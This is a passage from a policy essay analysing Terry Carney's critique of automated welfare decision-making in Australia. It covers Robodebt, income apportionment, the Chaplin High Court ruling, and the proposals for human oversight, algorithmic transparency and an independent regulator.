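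In September, Weisenberger (2026) reported in *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?* that nobody had yet validated the funding algorithm and the medical device regulator had not approved it. Until someone validates it, the fairness argument for I-CAN remains unproven. A tool that misses the same need in everyone would treat like cases alike, but it would treat them all badly. Carney's blind comparison would suit this problem well. Planners and the algorithm could each prepare budgets for the same people, and a jury that included disabled people could judge which budgets the recipients could live on.

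### Errors too old to recalculate

Income apportionment raises the question of what a government owes people when it can no longer work out the right answer. Until December 2020, Centrelink had to count wages in the fortnight in which someone "first earned, derived or received" them. But an employer's pay period often straddled two Centrelink fortnights, and payslips often didn't show which days the person had worked, so Centrelink spread the pay across both.

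Suppose someone earns $700 on a Saturday. The employer's week runs from Monday to Sunday, and a new Centrelink fortnight begins on the Thursday. All $700 belongs in the new fortnight, but spreading it evenly across the week puts $300 in the old fortnight.

The resulting errors were usually much smaller than Robodebt's and could go in either direction. Carney considers the mistake unintentional and dates it from 2004 to 2020, but in the Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision*, ministers traced the practice to the early 1990s. They put the median affected debt at $330 and the average age of the debts at 19 years. Up to 3 million people may have had debts calculated this way, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *High Court decision provides important clarity for up to three million people* (2026).

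Carney explains that Centrelink couldn't recalculate the debts precisely without knowing which days people had worked. It had the power to ask employers, but he says it chose not to routinely. He suggests it wanted to save money, stay on good terms with employers and perhaps stop claimants from gaming the system. If he is right, officials saved money at the time by not collecting the evidence that would later have corrected their mistakes.

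In late 2025 Parliament retrospectively validated the practice and set up a compensation scheme. The Department of Social Services (2026) describes one-off payments of up to $600 for each eligible debt. Carney puts the cost of the whole solution at $286 million, enough for at most about 477,000 full payments. He calls the sum arbitrary. Some people may receive more than they lost, while the scheme appears to offer nothing to people who were underpaid because of apportionment but never had a debt.

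The government could instead have cancelled all the affected debts, but it said this would be unfair to other debtors. Carney agrees with the Commonwealth Ombudsman that this was a weak reason, because the government had caused the errors. But Britain did less for its claimants when a similar problem arose in Universal Credit, its main working-age benefit. The British government refused to change the system because rebuilding it would cost too much.

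When Carney gave his lecture, the High Court had yet to decide a test case on apportionment. Matthew Chaplin worked casual shifts at a grocery store while receiving youth allowance in 2014 and 2015, and reported his net pay instead of his gross pay, as required. His payslips did not show which days he had worked. He argued that if the government couldn't establish when he had earned the money, it couldn't count the money at all. Rudge and O'Donovan (2026), in *Evidentiary Burdens and the Recovery of Social Security Debts*, presented the case as a test of how sure the Commonwealth must be before it recovers a debt.

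The High Court of Australia ruled unanimously against Chaplin on 17 June 2026, so his debt of $806.16 stood. *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services & Anor* (2026) held that when officials know someone received income but can't establish when they earned it, they must count it in the fortnight they received it. The ruling did not vindicate apportionment, which Legal Aid NSW's *Statement on calculating social security debts* (2026) still describes as a practice the legislation did not authorise.

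The Court's rule weakens the claim that nobody could have recalculated these debts. A payslip that doesn't show the days worked will often show the payday, which would now be enough to recalculate the debt. But these debts are 19 years old on average, so many of the payslips will have disappeared.

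## What human oversight and legal accountability does Carney want, and does Australia have them?

In 2020, Carney saw accountability mainly as something governments had to design into a system, so that its decisions would be lawful, transparent, procedurally fair and open to review. Australia had had guidance on how to do this since 2004, when the Administrative Review Council, a federal advisory body, published principles for automated decisions. Carney thought Robodebt would have caused far less trouble if its designers had followed them.

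Under the principles, Centrelink could first have asked the person for payslips or bank records. If these didn't arrive, for whatever reason, it would have had to get the fortnightly figures itself instead of using an average.

The principles were not binding, however, and the government had by then purported to abolish the council. Ian Callinan, a retired High Court judge who reviewed the tribunal, found this unlawful. Carney also did not expect governments to limit their use of machine learning voluntarily. The legal scholar Susan Morse had predicted that they would confine it to safe uses when they couldn't fully explain or trust it. After Robodebt, Carney called that a "somewhat heroic assumption" for Australia.

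### Would a human decision-maker be enough?

European Union law requires agencies to tell people when a decision involved no human, and gives them a period to ask for a human decision. Following Olsen and colleagues, Carney thought this might prove an "empty protection", because the official would often just confirm the computer's decision.

Deference is only part of the problem, because even officials as sceptical as Carney would like cannot correct a decision if they have no chance to intervene. The TCF's software cancelled payments before any official could consider whether the penalty was appropriate. The problem was plainer in aged care. The independent MP Kate Chaney told parliament, in a speech quoted in Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, that for most of a year an automated tool determined older people's support packages and staff could not override results they thought were wrong.

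The Royal Commission adopted a stronger version of human oversight. It quoted a joint submission by Allens Hub (2023), a technology law centre, that the ideal in some cases is partial automation, with a person making the final decision.

Aziz Huq, an American legal scholar, proposes a different entitlement, a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a program is well calibrated if the probabilities it gives match the actual results. For example, about 80 per cent of the debts it rates as 80 per cent likely to be real are real. Benedict Sheehy and Yee-Fui Ng, scholars of regulation and administrative law, use the phrase more loosely for a system that is serviced, updated and kept working as intended.

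Regular checks of this kind could have exposed Robodebt's averaging error without anyone having to complain, because staff would have recalculated a sample of debts from payslips. But a program that is right 95 per cent of the time still gets the other 5 per cent of cases wrong, and the people affected need someone to hear their case. Sheehy and Ng would also keep human oversight of adverse decisions, so claimants could have both entitlements.

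Carney wanted people involved at the review stage too. He worried in 2020 that vulnerable claimants would opt for online dispute resolution, where nobody could see that they were distressed or had lost track of the proceedings. He also feared that if agencies and tribunals both automated, each would reinforce the other and gradually displace more equitable ways of judging a case.

### Why almost nobody reached the tribunal

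By Carney's count, about 210 first-tier tribunal rulings went against Robodebt, and the government appealed none of them. An appeal would have led to a public hearing and a public ruling that the government would have had to apply to everyone. The Royal Commission found that officials deliberately avoided this. The department also delayed the formal decisions that would have let people seek outside review, so they had to keep arguing with officials or give up.

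Carney's estimate that one Robodebt decision in 2,000 reached the tribunal comes from dividing the number of cases there by the 794,000 debts. Nobody had labelled the cases, so departmental staff had to search debt files by hand for suspiciously steady runs of fortnightly earnings, which suggested averaging. The ratio implies roughly 400 cases, about 1 per cent of the tribunal's first-tier social security work.

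The figure counts debts; on Carney's total of 526,000 people, the same 400 cases would be about one per 1,300. Nobody knows how many others asked for an internal review and stopped there. Carney also describes the calculation as a world first, so we have no comparable figure for judging whether Robodebt's rate was unusually low or normal for welfare debts. Even if it was normal, a remedy that so few people use can't control a mass program by itself.

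### Carney's stress test of the reforms

In his 2026 article, Carney tests the reforms that followed the Royal Commission against two imaginary schemes. One is the same as Robodebt except that it is lawful, so a court would have no obvious reason to stop it. The other uses sophisticated machine learning or a language model. He doubts that, under the old rules, anything short of a change of government would have ended either scheme.

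People would still struggle to find out how such a scheme worked. The government rejected the Royal Commission's recommendation to end the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents, which means it could still keep crucial details secret by putting them in those documents. Federal agencies must publish statements about their use of AI, but the statements follow no common format and are not collected in one place. A February 2026 evaluation by Kimberlee Weatherall and colleagues, which Carney cites, found patchy compliance. A freedom of information request could confirm that a program was involved, but only if someone already suspected it.

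Someone who did find out could go to the new tribunal, and Carney thinks claimants are better protected there than before. It can publish anonymised reasons for important rulings, so the government can no longer hide a defeat by not appealing. But the tribunal chooses what to publish, and second-tier social security hearings are no longer public. The tribunal finalised 4,358 social security cases between October 2024 and June 2025, and by the end of July it had published 104 decisions.

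Language models may also bring the tribunal more work. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that they have drastically increased the workload of many tribunals and complaints bodies. If some of the extra cases come from claimants who would otherwise have given up, more mistakes will reach a tribunal, though longer queues would offset part of the benefit.

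A successful appeal then has to lead to a correction for everyone else. The tribunal's president must now report systemic problems to ministers, departments and the Administrative Review Council, which the government revived in 2024. An agency has three months to tell the council what it has done. The first referral, in December 2024, concerned income apportionment, and Carney says the tribunal passed that test "with flying colours", although the council decided not to hold an inquiry. The tribunal did not detect the unlawful TCF cancellations. The three-month response time is also a problem, because Robodebt at its peak raised 20,000 debts a week and could have raised another 260,000 in that time.

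No one can force the agency to fix the problem either. The government suspended recovery of apportioned debts fairly quickly after an adverse ruling, but took ten months to pause the TCF cancellations after recognising the fault. In 2025 Parliament gave the Commonwealth Ombudsman better access to agency records and required officials to assist its investigations. Carney is cautious about these changes because the Ombudsman already had strong powers during Robodebt but did not use them, and kept doubts about the scheme's legality out of its reports.

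A real case is useful here because the author of a thought experiment supplies the answers. According to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), it took complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a "Senate revolt" to change the aged-care tool, and the change covers only results that are "clearly incorrect". The fix was narrow but came within about a year, whereas Robodebt lasted more than three. It came mostly through political pressure, which fits the suggestion in Carney's 2025 lecture that non-legal measures may respond better to systemic injustice.

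### Should the algorithms be open?

Carney wants the government to carry out the Royal Commission's Recommendation 17.1 exactly as written. In it, the Commission called for a consistent legal framework, a clear path to review, and departmental websites that explain in plain language when and how automation is used. The Commission also said that business rules and algorithms should be available for independent experts to examine. In a 2024 consultation paper, the Attorney-General's Department asked how to balance transparency against protecting sensitive information about its systems, which Carney says is "the wrong question" in welfare.

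His main example is the Job Seeker Classification Instrument, the long-standing statistical tool that sorts unemployed people into levels of service. Some get well-funded help while others are largely left to manage online, and people must meet the requirements of their assigned level to keep their payment. The formula is secret, there are no published error rates, and staff do not routinely check or override the results. Claimants can't challenge their classification at the tribunal because it does not count as a final decision. In May 2026 the government announced that it would replace the tool.

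Carney would widen the legal meaning of "decision" to cover this kind of sorting. He would exclude programs that pick which possible frauds to investigate, because being picked by a program affects a person no more than being picked by a human investigator. He says a regulator should still check these programs for bias.

He applies the same rule to software that the government buys. If no company will sell a system on open terms, the government should build its own, even at greater cost. It should also renegotiate or replace the closed systems it already uses within a reasonable time. Carney allows no exception for fraud-detection rules in welfare, despite the objection that publishing them would help people evade them, although he accepts that areas such as customs may need a more nuanced approach.

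Carney agreed in 2020 that an algorithm's inner workings are not what needs explaining, but he was discussing one claimant at a hearing. Experts looking for a fault that affects everyone need to see the algorithm's rules. During Robodebt, even Peter Hanks KC, the experienced barrister in the Federal Court challenges, could not find out exactly how the scheme worked.

Carney now wants a right of access to the code on request, which goes well beyond the 2020 standard. This would be most useful for a simple system like Robodebt, where anyone who could read the rule could see the mistake. Outsiders may learn little from the code of a machine-learning system without the trained model and its data. They would probably learn more from published error rates for different groups of claimants.

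Carney also wants agencies to tell people that a program decided their case, early enough for them to act on it, and again when explaining their right to go to the tribunal. He wants this put in words that suit people with limited English or literacy. New provisions in the NDIS legislation require decision notices to include a statement that a computer program made the decision, if one did. He finds the intention promising, but thinks a bare statement would do little for someone who doesn't know what to do with it.

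### A regulator that does not wait for complaints

Ng and several co-authors (2020) had argued that public law should address systemic problems as well as individual rights. Carney's main proposal in 2026 is a regulator that would address both. He considered letting claimants challenge a program's design during an ordinary tribunal hearing, but thinks this could strain the tribunal and invite vexatious cases. He prefers to let them go directly to the oversight body that the Royal Commission proposed in Recommendation 17.2. That body would monitor and audit automated systems for technical faults, fairness, bias and ease of use.

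Carney considers Sheehy and Ng's design for an oversight body arguably the most effective so far. The body would review individual cases on request, take up high-profile matters automatically, and continually monitor whether systems were working properly. Carney adds that it needs enforcement powers. The government's consultation paper left out enforcement entirely.

He also wants the regulator to focus on harm instead of grading systems by risk as European rules do. His example is income apportionment, where each fortnightly error was small, so a regulator might have classed the calculation as low-risk, yet the errors built up over many years and affected a vast number of people. Carney is right that assessing one calculation at a time would have missed the problem, but he overstates it when he puts it on the same scale as Robodebt, because most of the errors were small.

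He also objects that officials would be guessing at what matters to people much poorer than themselves. He cites W. G. Runciman's 1966 research to argue that people on the economic margins may feel an accusation of wrongdoing, or any debt at all, more deeply than others do. Carney prefers a list of harms that Colin Watson and colleagues drew from a study of benefit claimants in Britain. It covers the time and money claimants spend on online systems, loss of control, risks such as damage to reputation, and harms specific to each service. He notes that the list leaves out the speed and scale of automation.

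In practice, the distinction between harm and risk is less clear. Before a system starts, it hasn't harmed anyone, so a regulator has to assess risk by estimating how likely harm is. A regulator also couldn't inspect every program equally closely. Carney's approach would change the estimate, because the regulator would count small losses across everyone affected and ask claimants what hurts them.

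Carney has become much more pessimistic about consultation. In 2023 he called designing systems with their users a non-negotiable first step, but in 2026 he wrote that "co-design offers little" when governments run it, because agencies usually decide before they consult people. Governments also keep large savings measures secret until they announce the budget. He suggests launching such measures as trials that users' feedback could change, and admits that the finance department would have to accept smaller savings.

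A regulator would leave that pressure for savings in place. Carney draws on research into the budget process, which found that the agency delivering welfare services could not change policies set by another department. It could therefore find large savings mainly by making its services cheaper or pursuing claimants harder. He says structural problems need structural remedies, but the regulator he proposes would mostly catch bad schemes after budget pressure had encouraged them.

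### What Australia has in December 2026

Australia has rebuilt its tribunal but has not created the regulator. Chaney told parliament in September that the government had accepted recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 but implemented neither. In July the government had promised a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies, led by the Attorney-General, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. No government bill appears to have followed.

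The National AI Plan, released in December 2025, does not fill the gap. The government had earlier considered mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI but now relies mainly on existing law. The plan led to an AI Safety Institute, set up in 2026 to oversee and coordinate the adoption of AI across government, but Carney finds its enforcement powers unclear. A separate policy now requires agencies to name someone accountable for each use of AI and to assess its risks. He sees a glimmer of "medium-light touch" oversight in this policy. But a policy written for AI could easily fail to cover a program as simple as Robodebt.

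A broader duty under privacy law begins on 10 December 2026. Organisations, including federal agencies, must disclose in their privacy policies when a program uses personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The duty also covers programs that inform such decisions, according to the privacy regulator's *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (OAIC, 2026). HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* adds that it may apply to ordinary software, even when a person makes the final decision. The duty would therefore probably have covered Robodebt. But a general privacy policy doesn't tell a claimant that a program decided their case, and Carney points out that agencies must disclose only that they use a program, not how it works.

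Chaney's private member's bill, introduced on 7 September 2026, comes closer to what Carney wants. It would require human override for high-risk decisions and give people a right to fast review. It would also provide for a public register of systems, explanations for the people affected, and audits by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, according to a summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). Carney would presumably dislike the bill's reliance on risk categories, since an error like apportionment might never qualify as high-risk. The bill's prospects also look poor. Of the five other bills that OPAX lists under Chaney's name, four have dropped off parliament's agenda and the fifth is still pending.

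Some of the TCF's harshest penalties were due to resume in late October 2026. In December 2025, the employment department promised that public servants would always take part in decisions to impose them. It also said it was making the necessary IT changes and improving staff training. But advocates told Brookes (2026) that the government had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decision-making (*‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*). Under Carney's proposals, an independent regulator could have examined the software before the penalties restarted.
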